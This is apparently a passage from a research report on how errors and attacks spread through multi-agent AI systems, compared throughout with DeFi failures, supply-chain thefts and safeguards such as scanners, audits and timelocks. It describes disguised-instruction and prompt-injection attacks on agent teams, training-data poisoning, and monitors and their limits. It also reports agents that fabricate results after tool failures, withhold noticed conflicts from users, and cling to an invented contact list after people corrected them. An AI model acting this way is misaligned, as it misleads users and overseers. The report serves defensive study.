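In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of three or four agents built with six software kits. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents form a chain, and each builds on the work of those before it. CrewAI and LangGraph use a star, in which a manager exchanges messages with each worker. AutoGen and CAMEL use a mesh, in which every agent reads one shared conversation. The paper does not name the model that powered the agents.

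Their first test imitated an ordinary mistake. They gave one agent an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six systems, every agent did in every run. In LangChain, an average of 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, which made little difference. However, the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow, so the test doesn't measure how easily an error gains trust.

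The second test imitated an attacker who could send the team a single message. The tasks covered data analysis, mathematics and science questions. Each combination of system, subject and type of attack was run 60 times. The table shows the share of runs in which the false claim ended up in the final result.

| How the false claim appeared | CrewAI | The other five systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 0–3% | 0–47% |
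| Presented as an approved instruction | 32–52% | 85–100% |
| Presented as a security concern | 33–47% | 77–100% |

Plain statements mostly failed, so the agents did not believe everything they read. The shape of the network does not fully explain the results, because LangGraph did far worse than CrewAI even though both are star networks.

### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with equations like those for an infectious disease:

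s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) f_i(t)

f_i(t) = 1 − ∏_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))

Here s_i(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the error in round t, and a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise. β is the probability that one message from an agent relying on the error persuades a reader, and δ is the probability that an agent drops the error from one round to the next. The symbol ∏_j means the product over all agents j, and f_i(t) is the probability that at least one message persuades agent i. The first equation adds the probability that agent i keeps the error to the probability that it newly adopts it.

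For a mesh of five agents, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. One mistaken colleague therefore persuades an agent 37% of the time. If all four colleagues are mistaken, the probability is

1 − (1 − 0.37)⁴ ≈ 84%

The model treats the four messages as separate attempts at persuasion, even if all four repeat the same source.

The equations also give a rule for when a small error will grow:

β ρ(A) > δ

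A is the table of all the a_ij values. Its spectral radius ρ(A), the size of its largest eigenvalue, roughly measures how strongly messages circulate. For the five-agent mesh, ρ(A) is 4, so the left side is 1.48, far above the estimated δ of 0.025.

The rule fails for a one-way chain. Messages in such a chain never return to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the rule predicts no growth. But in Xie and colleagues' five-agent chain, the error reached 92% of the agents. A designer could use the rule as a warning about loops but not as evidence that a chain is safe. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

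The good match between the equations and the data is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers planted a meaningless codeword, ran 20 trials for each network and fitted β and δ to four points on each curve, which is fairly easy with two adjustable numbers. On the records of the attacks, the model was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

### Where the error enters

An error planted with the manager of a star-shaped team spread to the whole team in both CrewAI and LangGraph. An error planted with a worker reached only 16% of the team in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph, because the other workers receive it only if the manager repeats it.

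*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu et al., 2026) compared giving a false fact to every agent in a team with giving one to a single agent. It tested three Qwen models in six team arrangements, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. When every agent received the false fact, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one did, it fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when all their agents received the false fact.

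Yu and colleagues found that misleading one agent had a small effect, while Xie and colleagues found near-total spread, but the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on the error. The agents also had different information. In Yu and colleagues' Qwen teams, the agents that did not receive the false fact still had the correct material to compare with another agent's claim. In Xie and colleagues' study, later agents often had only the first agent's version to work from.

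### False results from tools

An error can also enter through a tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tool results altered to include plausible errors. They ran the main tests three times. They also asked each model the same questions without the tool, to find out which answers it already knew.

| Tool | Task | Repeated the false result | Repeated it despite knowing the answer |
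|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | 68% | 56% |
| Another agent | Summaries drawn from 45 documents | 40% | 27% |
| Program that runs code | 300 arithmetic problems | 36% | 34% |

The search figures ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83% for GPT-5.4 nano. In a smaller test, four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, repeated about half of the false search results.

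The agents sometimes noticed the problem but still passed on the error. In 96% of the arithmetic runs in which one Qwen model gave the false result, its reasoning mentioned a conflict. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4% of the answers that repeated a false result warned the user. A second agent that receives an answer without a warning has no sign that the first agent noticed a conflict.

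Agents may also trust a result more because it comes from a tool. Six models repeated 40% of false arithmetic results when they came through a tool call, but only 2% when the user supplied the same numbers. Telling agents to check suspicious results with further tool calls reduced the 40% to 30%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. For web search, the same instruction reduced the rate only from 75% to 70%.

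*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that received faithful, misleading or no results from the same tool. Agents that were persistently misled could do worse than those that received no results.

Agents can create errors of their own when a tool fails. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), they made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. They reported the failure honestly when the tool returned a clear failure message, so toolmakers can prevent many of these errors by including one.

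### When more agents help

More agents help if they make different mistakes. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose that several agents do the same small task and vote on the answer. If each of five agents is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

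Suppose one percentage point of each agent's 5% error rate comes from a false document that all five read. The vote then goes wrong at least 1% of the time, and adding more agents that read the same document would not lower that minimum.

Voting also reduces errors only if each agent is right more often than wrong. If five agents each independently repeated the same false search result 68% of the time, a majority would repeat it about 81% of the time.

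Models from different companies can still make the same error if they rely on the same source, just as lenders with different code can all be harmed by one bad price oracle. All 14 models tested by Yang and colleagues correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to a monkey called Albert II when given altered search results.

Agents that run on the same model plausibly miss the same errors. But Yu and colleagues built each team from a single Qwen model, so their results cannot show whether a team of different models would have caught more.

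An agent that has read another agent's mistake is also bad at judging it. Xie and colleagues had agents review their own messages before sending them, but the review gave the agents no new evidence, and 81% to 99% of the disguised attacks still succeeded.

Early correction leaves less work to redo. In another of the group's tests, a correction at step 2 came after an average of one contaminated round, and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9. Some increase is nearly automatic because more rounds pass before a later correction, so this result does not show that agents become harder to correct over time.

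### Failures without an attacker

Experiments with planted errors do not measure how often teams of agents fail on their own. The best-known study of these ordinary failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. Patel and colleagues report that it covers more than 1,600 runs in seven agent systems and identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The study also found that a single agent often did better than a team using the same model.

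*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 42% of the failures found were in design, 37% in coordination and 21% in checking. It attributes these figures to an analysis of just over 200 runs, so they may not hold for the full 1,600. They don't measure how likely a run is to fail.

The 37% also does not measure errors spreading between agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to its own agents and classifies 32% of the failures as coordination failures. The largest part of that, 13%, consists of cases where an agent's actions did not match its stated reasoning, which can happen when an agent works alone. Ignoring another agent's input accounted for 2% and withholding information for under 1%.

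Developers' bug reports also suggest that much of the trouble is in the software around the models. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) covers 944 reports from 21 projects. The most common problems concerned running and coordinating the agents. In one example, a manager agent sent structured data to a tool that expected plain text. Such a fault can stop the work without misleading anyone.

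### Checking messages before they spread

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a program that intercepts every message between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets supported claims through and sends contradicted ones back for rewriting. It handles the remaining claims according to one of three settings. The fastest labels them uncertain and forwards them, the middle one looks up those from influential agents, and the strictest looks up all of them.

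They tested it on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, with 120 runs for each combination of system, defence and type of attack. The table also includes two existing defences. AGrail blocks whole messages, and a control-flow guard restricts which agent may act next. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and they largely determine the cost of running it.

| Defence | Runs free of the error | Runs with a usable, error-free result | Tokens per usable result |
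|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

In a separate test without any defence, only 2% of runs stayed free of the error. The averages in the table are higher partly because they include the plainly stated claims, which usually fail anyway. For the two disguised attacks alone, the fastest setting kept about 86% of runs free of the error and the strictest kept about 93%. The lowest single result was 58%, for the fastest setting on LangGraph.

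AGrail and the control-flow guard stopped many errors but usually stopped the work too. The new program did better because it could remove one claim and let the rest of the message through. When the researchers kept the checks but stopped blocking bad claims, only 3% of runs stayed free of the error.

The program looked up uncertain claims in a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company could build one for its own product data, but it would find it much harder to confirm the information a stranger's tool returns about the outside world.

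### Detecting a cascade and finding its source

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to detect a spreading attack from the pattern of influence between agents, without judging whether any message is true. The program estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's next behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts. It does this for messages, shared memory, tool results, and signs such as delays and errors.

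The program arranges these estimates in a matrix and calculates its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strongest and second-strongest patterns of influence. The warning sign is a rise in all three of λ₁, λ₁ + λ₂ and λ₂/λ₁, which suggests that several patterns are reinforcing one another. Before raising an alarm, the program checks for further evidence, such as influence spreading through more than one channel or warning signs that last for several turns.

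The researchers ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, on each of four agent systems, for 2,908 runs in total. Most used GPT-5.4. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks overall. On AutoGen it detected 87%, compared with 65% for the best rival method that worked during the run and 71% for a language model that read the whole log afterwards. It caught 79% of the AutoGen attacks within five turns, compared with 52% for the best rival.

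CASPIAN's detection rates on another system, LLM Debate, are hard to reconcile. The rate is 84% in the comparison with rival methods, but no higher than 76% for any type of attack in the detailed results.

A 5% false-alarm rate would also be a burden in ordinary use. More than three quarters of the test scenarios were attacks. If instead only one run in 1,000 were an attack, 1,000 runs would produce about 50 false alarms and an average of 0.79 correct ones. An operator could use such alarms to slow the agent down or ask for a second check, but stopping the work each time would be disruptive.

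Finding the source of an attack is harder than detecting the attack. CASPIAN identified the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the system and the test set. It correctly identified the starting agent, the main relay and the main amplifier together in only 33% to 51%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary failures in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, using complete logs of 184 failed runs. GPT-5 named the responsible agent in 45% of cases and the exact step in 16%. Models were generally less accurate on longer logs, so the researchers first narrowed each log to the most unusual fifth of its steps and their immediate context. Their best combination of methods then named the agent in 72% of cases and the step in 50%.

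### From one team to several companies

Both CASPIAN and the message-checking program need access to the whole team of agents. In the theft from Grok's wallet, xAI ran one agent and Bankr the other, and neither company could have installed a monitor across both. When Venkatesh and colleagues gave CASPIAN access to only the messages between agents, its detection rate fell from 79% to 61%.

The experiments are also short. The codeword test lasted five rounds, while 20 days passed between the issue that probably exposed Cline's token and the unauthorised release. Tests that start every run with clean memory and end it with an answer leave out this kind of delay.

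The percentages in these studies apply to false statements, which an agent can reject. They are of little use for understanding the Trivy and LiteLLM thefts, because an attacker can use a stolen credential without persuading anyone.

More realistic tests of tools are becoming possible. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and introduces permanent, temporary or intermittent faults. The mix of faults comes from 57,240 discussions in 1,774 public code repositories, so it reflects real problems with strangers' tools.

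The findings about shared sources and central positions probably carry over best to systems that span several companies, because they depend on which agents read what and not on a particular model. The exact rates could be higher or lower in those systems. Separate companies may use different models and sources, which gives their agents more chances to catch an error. But the agents also see less of one another's evidence, so they may have to accept or reject claims they cannot check. None of these experiments measures which effect is larger.

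## What the financial and agent failures share, and where they differ

Real incidents are harder to compare than experiments because they happened to different systems and some are better documented than others. The table covers five financial incidents and five agent incidents. A link is a handover from one organisation's systems to another's. Time to harm is measured from the first known failure to the first loss elsewhere. Time to containment is measured from that loss until somebody closed the main route by which the failure spread.

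| Case | What passed | Links | Time to harm | Time to containment | Did each part work as designed? | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bZx, second attack | Data (price) | 1 | One transaction | Unknown | Apparently | Unknown |
| Venus and LUNA | Data (price) | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Bonzo Lend | Data (price) | 1 | Seconds | 50 minutes | No, the oracle's verifier was faulty | Bonzo and the Hedera Foundation, if they reimburse users as promised |
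| Kelp and Aave | Data (bridge message), then value | 2 | 43 days | 46 minutes at the bridge, 77 at Aave | The contracts did, but LayerZero's hacked servers did not | Donors and Aave, under the recovery plan |
| Stream Finance | Value | 4 | Over 3 weeks, if the founders' complaint is right | Unknown | Apparently, though some price feeds did not follow the market | Stream's customers and depositors at several lenders |
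| Salesloft Drift | Authority, then data | 1 | Unknown | 12 days for Salesforce, longer for email | Salesforce did, but Salesloft failed to protect its tokens | Salesloft's customers |
| Cline | Data (text), then authority and code | 1 | Probably 20 days | 8 hours | Mostly, but Cline revoked the wrong token | Users who had to remove unwanted software |
| Trivy and LiteLLM | Code and authority | At least 2 | About 3 weeks | 2.5 hours for LiteLLM's March releases, unknown for stolen credentials | No, attackers altered both programs | Mercor and others, total unknown |
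| Grok and Bankr | Data (text), then value | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly, but Bankr had dropped its block on Grok | Disputed, and about 80% came back |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | Data (instructions), then code and authority | 1 | Unknown | About 3 weeks on the registry, unknown for installed copies | No, the skills were malicious | Unknown |

The steps on a blockchain were fast, and most of the others were slow. The Kelp thief broke into LayerZero's ordinary computer systems 43 days before the theft, then needed less than 80 minutes to turn the stolen tokens into borrowed ether. About three weeks passed between the first break-in at Trivy and its first malicious release. Agent operators may have more time than DeFi lenders to stop a failure from spreading, provided they notice it. Ten well-documented cases cannot establish how common such delays are.

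Closing the route did not always end the harm. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* reports that the ether available to withdraw from Aave's main Ethereum market fell from $689 million at 17:00 UTC to $1.5 million by 19:00, around the time Aave froze rsETH. Depositors who could not withdraw then borrowed stablecoins to get their money out, which emptied the USDT and USDC pools within 12 hours.

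### Trust that nobody rechecked

In most of these cases, a component relied on a check that somebody else had done badly or not at all. Bonzo accepted any price that Supra's verifier had approved, LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without pinning its version, and Bankr treated Grok's posts as orders from the wallet's owner.

Code audits seldom cover such outside dependencies, so OpenZeppelin suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if any one of them were compromised. The question is a good one, though OpenZeppelin sells this kind of wider assessment. For Kelp's bridge, the worst outcome was the loss of the whole escrow, and for Smithery it was an attacker gaining control of about 3,000 servers.

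A failure tends to do the most harm when it starts at a supplier that many others share. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 1.43 million public skills and used a normalised Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly developers reuse components. The coefficient is 0 if developers reuse everything equally and approaches 1 if they nearly all reuse the same few components. It was 0.925 for skills that other skills depend on and 0.944 for software packages, compared with 0.87 for npm, which is known for its concentration. The 20 most reused skills accounted for 14% of all dependencies between skills.

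### Sound parts in an unsafe combination

Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, try to define when it is safe to combine contracts. They start from maximal extractable value (MEV), the most that attackers could take. An earlier test, by Babel and colleagues, compares the whole blockchain before and after somebody adds new contracts:

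MEV(S | Δ) ≤ (1 + ε) MEV(S)

S is the existing blockchain, Δ is the new contracts, S | Δ is the two together, and ε is the increase the test allows. Suppose a new contract takes bets on a token's price and reads that price from an exchange. A rich trader can move the price and win the bet, so the contract adds to what attackers can take and fails a strict version of the test.

Bartoletti and colleagues point out that a contract can pass this test and still lose everything. Suppose attackers can already take $100 from S, and the new contract holds another $100. If robbing the new contract makes it impossible to rob S, the most they can take is still $100. A harmless contract can also fail the test, for example one that gives its money away on purpose.

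Their own test counts only losses from the new contracts. The combination is safe if attackers who can use everything else on the blockchain cannot take more from the new contracts than they could by using those contracts alone. Developers can ensure this, with some conditions on how tokens flow, by making sure that nothing attackers do elsewhere can change the data the new contracts read. bZx lacked this protection, because trades on other exchanges changed the price it read.

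An agent that reads email or web pages breaks the safety condition by design, since strangers write what it reads. Meeting the condition is enough to make an agent safe, but one that breaks it can still be safe if its tools give an attacker little to take.

The formal model also assumes that contracts never call one another in a circle, which lets a reviewer start with the contracts that depend on nothing and work upwards. Jia and colleagues found that 30% of skills with dependencies had a circle somewhere in the chain. Reviewers would have to assess the skills in each circle together.

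### Losses for people who did not choose the risk

Aave's depositors did not choose the settings of Kelp's bridge, and the people whose identity documents Mercor held did not choose LiteLLM. Some people could also get out more easily than others with the same exposure. A commenter on Aave's incident report pointed out that users with bots could withdraw as soon as somebody repaid a loan, while ordinary depositors could not watch so closely.

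Donors could make up Aave's losses because the losses were money. Nobody can do the same for a person whose documents have leaked.

### Where the comparison with DeFi breaks down

A smart contract follows fixed rules, so outsiders can calculate what it will do. Within two days of the Kelp theft, Aave had recalculated the health of 119 users' positions under both ways of dividing the loss. An operator cannot calculate an agent's behaviour this way, because the agent's response to an email can change with the email's wording or the model the agent runs on.

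Blockchain transactions are also public, which sometimes lets strangers intervene. OpenZeppelin describes an attack on the Rainbow Bridge in August 2022 in which an automatic watchdog challenged a false report within 31 seconds and no user lost money. In July 2023 an outsider took $5.4 million from a pool at the exchange Curve before an attacker could, and returned it the same day. In August 2024 outsiders similarly rescued about $14 million from the Ronin Bridge.

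A company that sells monitoring picked these successes, and nobody stopped the Kelp thief in time. But public records helped afterwards. According to *Initial takeaways LayerZero DVN incident*, Kelp contacted Security Alliance's emergency team an hour after the theft, and other DeFi services paused as a precaution while several companies traced the cause. Outsiders could not have helped Salesloft's customers in this way, because the records of who was reading their data were private.

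When a thief steals a crypto token, its owner can see that it is gone, and somebody may be able to freeze it. Arbitrum's council froze about a quarter of what the Kelp thief took, though North Korea's creditors have an unresolved claim to the frozen funds.

A thief who copies an email leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft, and nobody can retrieve every copy. Owners can at least cancel a stolen password or access token.

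Unlike a contract, an agent can stop mid-task and ask a person about an order that looks odd. A contract can only follow its rules, although its developers can build in a delay or let somebody pause it. Asking helps only if the agent recognises the problem and the right person answers carefully. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face repeated approval requests start to approve them by reflex.

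### Whether ordinary software is the better comparison

Several of the agent failures, including those at LiteLLM and Cline, were at least partly ordinary software attacks that used stolen credentials. A sceptic could fairly argue that people protecting agents should study npm and PyPI rather than DeFi.

The study by Jia and colleagues supports this view, because skills depend heavily on those same registries. When a skill relied on an npm package, the package came through another skill in 72% of cases, and the figure for PyPI was 73%. A reviewer who read only the skill called windows-95-web-designer would have seen that it named three other skills and no packages, but those three skills brought in 1,754 packages.

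The usual tools for listing a program's components work poorly on skills, however. Jia and colleagues tested five on 500 skills, and none found more than 18% of the dependencies. One reason is that the tools look only for packages, which made up 28% of the dependencies. Another is that only 1.4% of all the skills had a field for declaring dependencies. The researchers' own tool found 98%, though on a test set they built themselves.

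Even a complete list of packages would leave out much of what makes an agent dangerous. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that installing an MCP server adds both code and descriptions that influence what the agent decides to do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) notes that traditional package managers do not record which permissions a component needs when it runs. *AgentFlow* (2026) proposes listing which tools each agent can call, what those tools can reach and which safeguards protect high-impact actions.

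Ordinary software is still the better guide to how malicious code and stolen credentials spread. DeFi adds cases like Venus, where the lender lost money even though nobody altered any code. DeFi losses also have a market price, and the records are detailed enough for researchers to study the whole system. *Systemic Risk in DeFi* (2026), for example, uses blockchain data to track how much different kinds of service add to overall risk. Researchers could not do this with agents' private records.

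DeFi also resembles agents in when its parts are combined. Software developers usually choose their dependencies before they release a program, but an agent may pick its next tool in the middle of a task, and a DeFi user can combine contracts in a single transaction that none of their makers planned. The contracts then react automatically. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025) argues that this usually makes failures spread faster in DeFi than in traditional finance. An agent that acts without approval, as Bankr did, can also pass on a failure automatically.

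### Routes of spread that the cases leave out

The framework by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, helps check whether these cases miss a major way for failures to spread. It is deliberately selective and covers only failures between agents, so it cannot prove a list complete.

Reid and colleagues write that failures in open environments can spread through shared infrastructure, trust between agents, or signals that many agents act on. The malicious skills spread through shared infrastructure, and Grok's message to Bankr exploited trust. None of the agent cases involved a shared signal. The closest parallel is the run on Aave, in which depositors all reacted to the same shortage.

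Reid and colleagues imagine a market in which many shopping agents switch to whichever seller has just cut its price. The sudden demand leads that seller to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next one, and the cycle repeats. Each agent does what its user wants, but together they destabilise the market. Reid and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent, when automated trading programs, which did not use language models, helped to briefly wipe roughly $1 trillion off US share values.

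None of the failures in these cases began with a flaw in a shared model, either. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also cite experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, who poisoned a small part of the data used to train agents. Attempts to make the resulting models leak confidential information succeeded over 80% of the time, and the weakness survived further training. Every agent built on such a model could inherit the weakness.

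Harmful instructions could also copy themselves from agent to agent, like a computer virus. Reid and colleagues report that researchers found 506 attempts at prompt injection in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. This figure does not measure how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

Errors can also persist in files that agents share. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment that uses models from several companies. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude agent that could not find the list created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. There was no attacker, and using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading.

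The shortage of public cases like these is only weak evidence that they are rare. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from different organisations interact, each organisation normally keeps its own logs, and there may be nobody who can combine them. A failure that crosses several companies could look like a small, unrelated fault to each of them.

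## Safeguards that keep a bad component from being trusted

Failures that cross several companies are hard to trace, so it is better to reject a bad component before anyone relies on it. DeFi developers try to do this by having experts review code, announcing changes in advance, locking components to specific versions and requiring several approvals. Agent developers can use the same methods, though some work less well for agents.

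### What audits have achieved in DeFi

In a smart-contract audit, outside experts read the code and report the flaws they find. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) compared 776 DeFi projects on Ethereum and BNB Chain. By the end of April 2022, attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited projects (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). The comparison includes only 56 attacked projects, however, and teams that pay for an audit may also be more careful in other ways.

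In *Auditing Smart Contracts* (2025), Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues studied nearly 10,000 audit reports and more than 300 security breaches. In their raw data, projects audited before launch were more likely to be hacked than those without an audit, perhaps because riskier projects are more eager to hire auditors. After the researchers corrected for this in several ways, audits in general were not reliably linked to fewer breaches, but audits by the best-known firms were, as were bug bounties. Audit quality therefore seems to matter, although a firm's reputation is an imperfect measure of how carefully it reviewed a particular contract.

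Audited projects still lose a great deal of money. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, counted 218 exploits from January 2022 to March 2026 and found that 105 of them, or 48%, hit projects with at least one public audit. That sounds damning, but it depends on how many projects have audits. In the sample used by Zhou and colleagues, 73% did. If the same share applied here, an audited project would have faced about a third of the risk of an unaudited one:

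(48 / 73) / (52 / 27) ≈ 0.34

The two studies cover different projects and years, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the 48% figure is not evidence that audits fail.

### Outside the scope of an audit

An audit covers particular code at a particular time. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) covers 68 incidents in the first half of 2026 at projects with earlier public audits. In 46 of them, the attack took a route that no auditor had examined. At Polymarket, a betting site, the attack came through another company's script on the website. These 46 incidents accounted for 94.4% of the money lost in the 68. Excluding the thefts from Kelp and the exchange Drift Protocol, which made up most of the losses, the share is 72.1%. Two of the authors work for ack3, which sells reviews that go beyond the usual scope.

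In the 20 incidents where the attack did fall within an audit's scope, half the audits were at least 18 months old.

Immunefi reports that stolen keys and other infrastructure failures fell from 30.7% of DeFi losses in 2022 to 10.3% in 2025. Its figures exclude exchanges such as Bybit. Most of the 2025 losses came from flaws in program logic, which auditors look for.

Some developers go further and use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has certain stated properties. Certora (2025), a firm that does this work, says that every version of the exchange Balancer had undergone several audits and formal verification. Attackers still exploited a rounding error there in November 2025. A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. An audit also can't cover code written after it, and Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of OpenZeppelin, write that their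 firm had audited Balancer before its developers introduced the flaw.

*Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) tested five automated tools on 127 real attacks. According to Beyer's summary, the tools would have prevented only a minority of them.

A review of Kelp's code could not have shown whether LayerZero's servers were secure, but an auditor can record that the bridge trusts one verifier and work out what happens if that verifier is wrong. *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) proposes doing this with a formal model of the kind its publisher, Runtime Verification, sells. The model lists everyone a system trusts and what an attacker would gain by taking over each of them.

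### Scanners for skills

Skill registries rely mostly on automated scanners because they receive far too many skills for experts to read. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate study with a similar name, includes an outside test of the scanner SkillFortify. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* introduced SkillFortify and tested it on examples the scanner's makers had generated.

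| Scanner | Who tested it | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, with the model Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| ClawHub's own rules | Yang and colleagues | 7.4% | 0% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | *MalSkillBench* | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% |
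| SkillFortify | Its makers | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillFortify | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 25.3% | 49.9% |

The two SkillFortify results are a reason not to trust a scanner's score on its makers' own examples. The rest of the table shows a trade-off, since scanners that catch nearly everything also flag many harmless skills.

Even the best balance, from skill-vetter, would cause trouble in a large registry. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious. The scanner catches 93 of them and also flags about 624 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 13% of the skills it flags are malicious:

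93 / (93 + 624) ≈ 13%

Blocking every flagged skill in a registry would anger hundreds of honest developers, but if the registry only displayed warnings, users would learn to ignore them. ClawHub may already have this problem. Yang and colleagues found that one of its three scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, flagged 45.8% of the skills it had checked there as not recommended for installation.

Many false alarms arise because useful skills do things that malicious skills also do. One scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because the skill sent a key to the calling service that had issued it, which is the normal way to log in. Missing a malicious skill is a more worrying mistake. When Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, missed one, it had usually detected the harmful behaviour but classified it as harmless or out of scope.

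Registries could screen skills better at little cost. A skill-vetter scan with Qwen3.6 costs about a tenth of a cent, yet none of the five registries that Yang and colleagues examined used it. Two of the five had no scanner, including SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files.

A company can also scan skills itself. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes running SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at Workloft, a company that runs a group of agents. The scanner raised 276 serious alerts, none for anything malicious, but it also blocked nine of ten malicious skills the company had planted as a test. It would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items, so Workloft treats a block as a reason for a person to check the item, not as a final decision.

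Audits and scans can keep out many bad components, but a clean result is little evidence that outside services, later changes, or web pages an agent reads when following a skill are safe. A component should not get wider permissions just because it passed.

### Waiting before a change takes effect

A timelock is a contract that holds an approved change for a fixed period, often a day or more, before it takes effect. The change is public during that time, so users can examine it and withdraw their money if they object. Timelocks are meant to counter attacks like the one on Drift Protocol in April 2026. Gattermayer and colleagues report that the attackers took over the authority to change the exchange's settings, then used it to control which collateral the exchange accepted and how it priced that collateral. The attackers stole $285 million.

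A delay helps only if somebody uses it to stop a bad change. The proposal that emptied Beanstalk in April 2022 had been public for about a day before the attacker borrowed enough votes to pass it, and nobody stopped it. A delay also holds up repairs. In September 2021, an update to the lender Compound caused it to give some users far too many of its tokens. The mistake was public, but nobody could correct it for about a week, while a fix went through voting and the timelock.

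For agents, the closest equivalent is to refuse any new version of a package or skill until it has been public for some time. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of this rule.

| Malicious release | Time until removal or replacement | Would a one-day wait have helped? | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2.5 hours | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Under 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
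| Trivy 0.69.4 | Over 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Cline 2.3.0 | 8 hours | Yes | Yes |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | About 8 days | No | Probably not |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | 3 weeks | No | No |

A one-day wait would have been enough in four of the six cases. But these are only the attacks that somebody discovered, and those that take longer to discover may be under-represented. A rule that checks only the age of a version label can also fail. The attacker who took over Trivy's add-on moved old version labels to new code, which such a rule would have let through. The wait has to start from the last change to the code itself.

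Users who wait before installing a new release benefit from other people's discoveries. StepSecurity flagged the altered Cline package within 14 minutes, but the person who exposed the March release of LiteLLM had installed it. If everyone waited, some attacks would take longer to discover, so waiting works best when registries and security firms scan new releases before anyone uses them. npm has moved in this direction. Its owner, GitHub, lets maintainers stage a release by uploading it for approval before it becomes public. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announces that maintainers can now approve a staged package only after a malware scan has finished.

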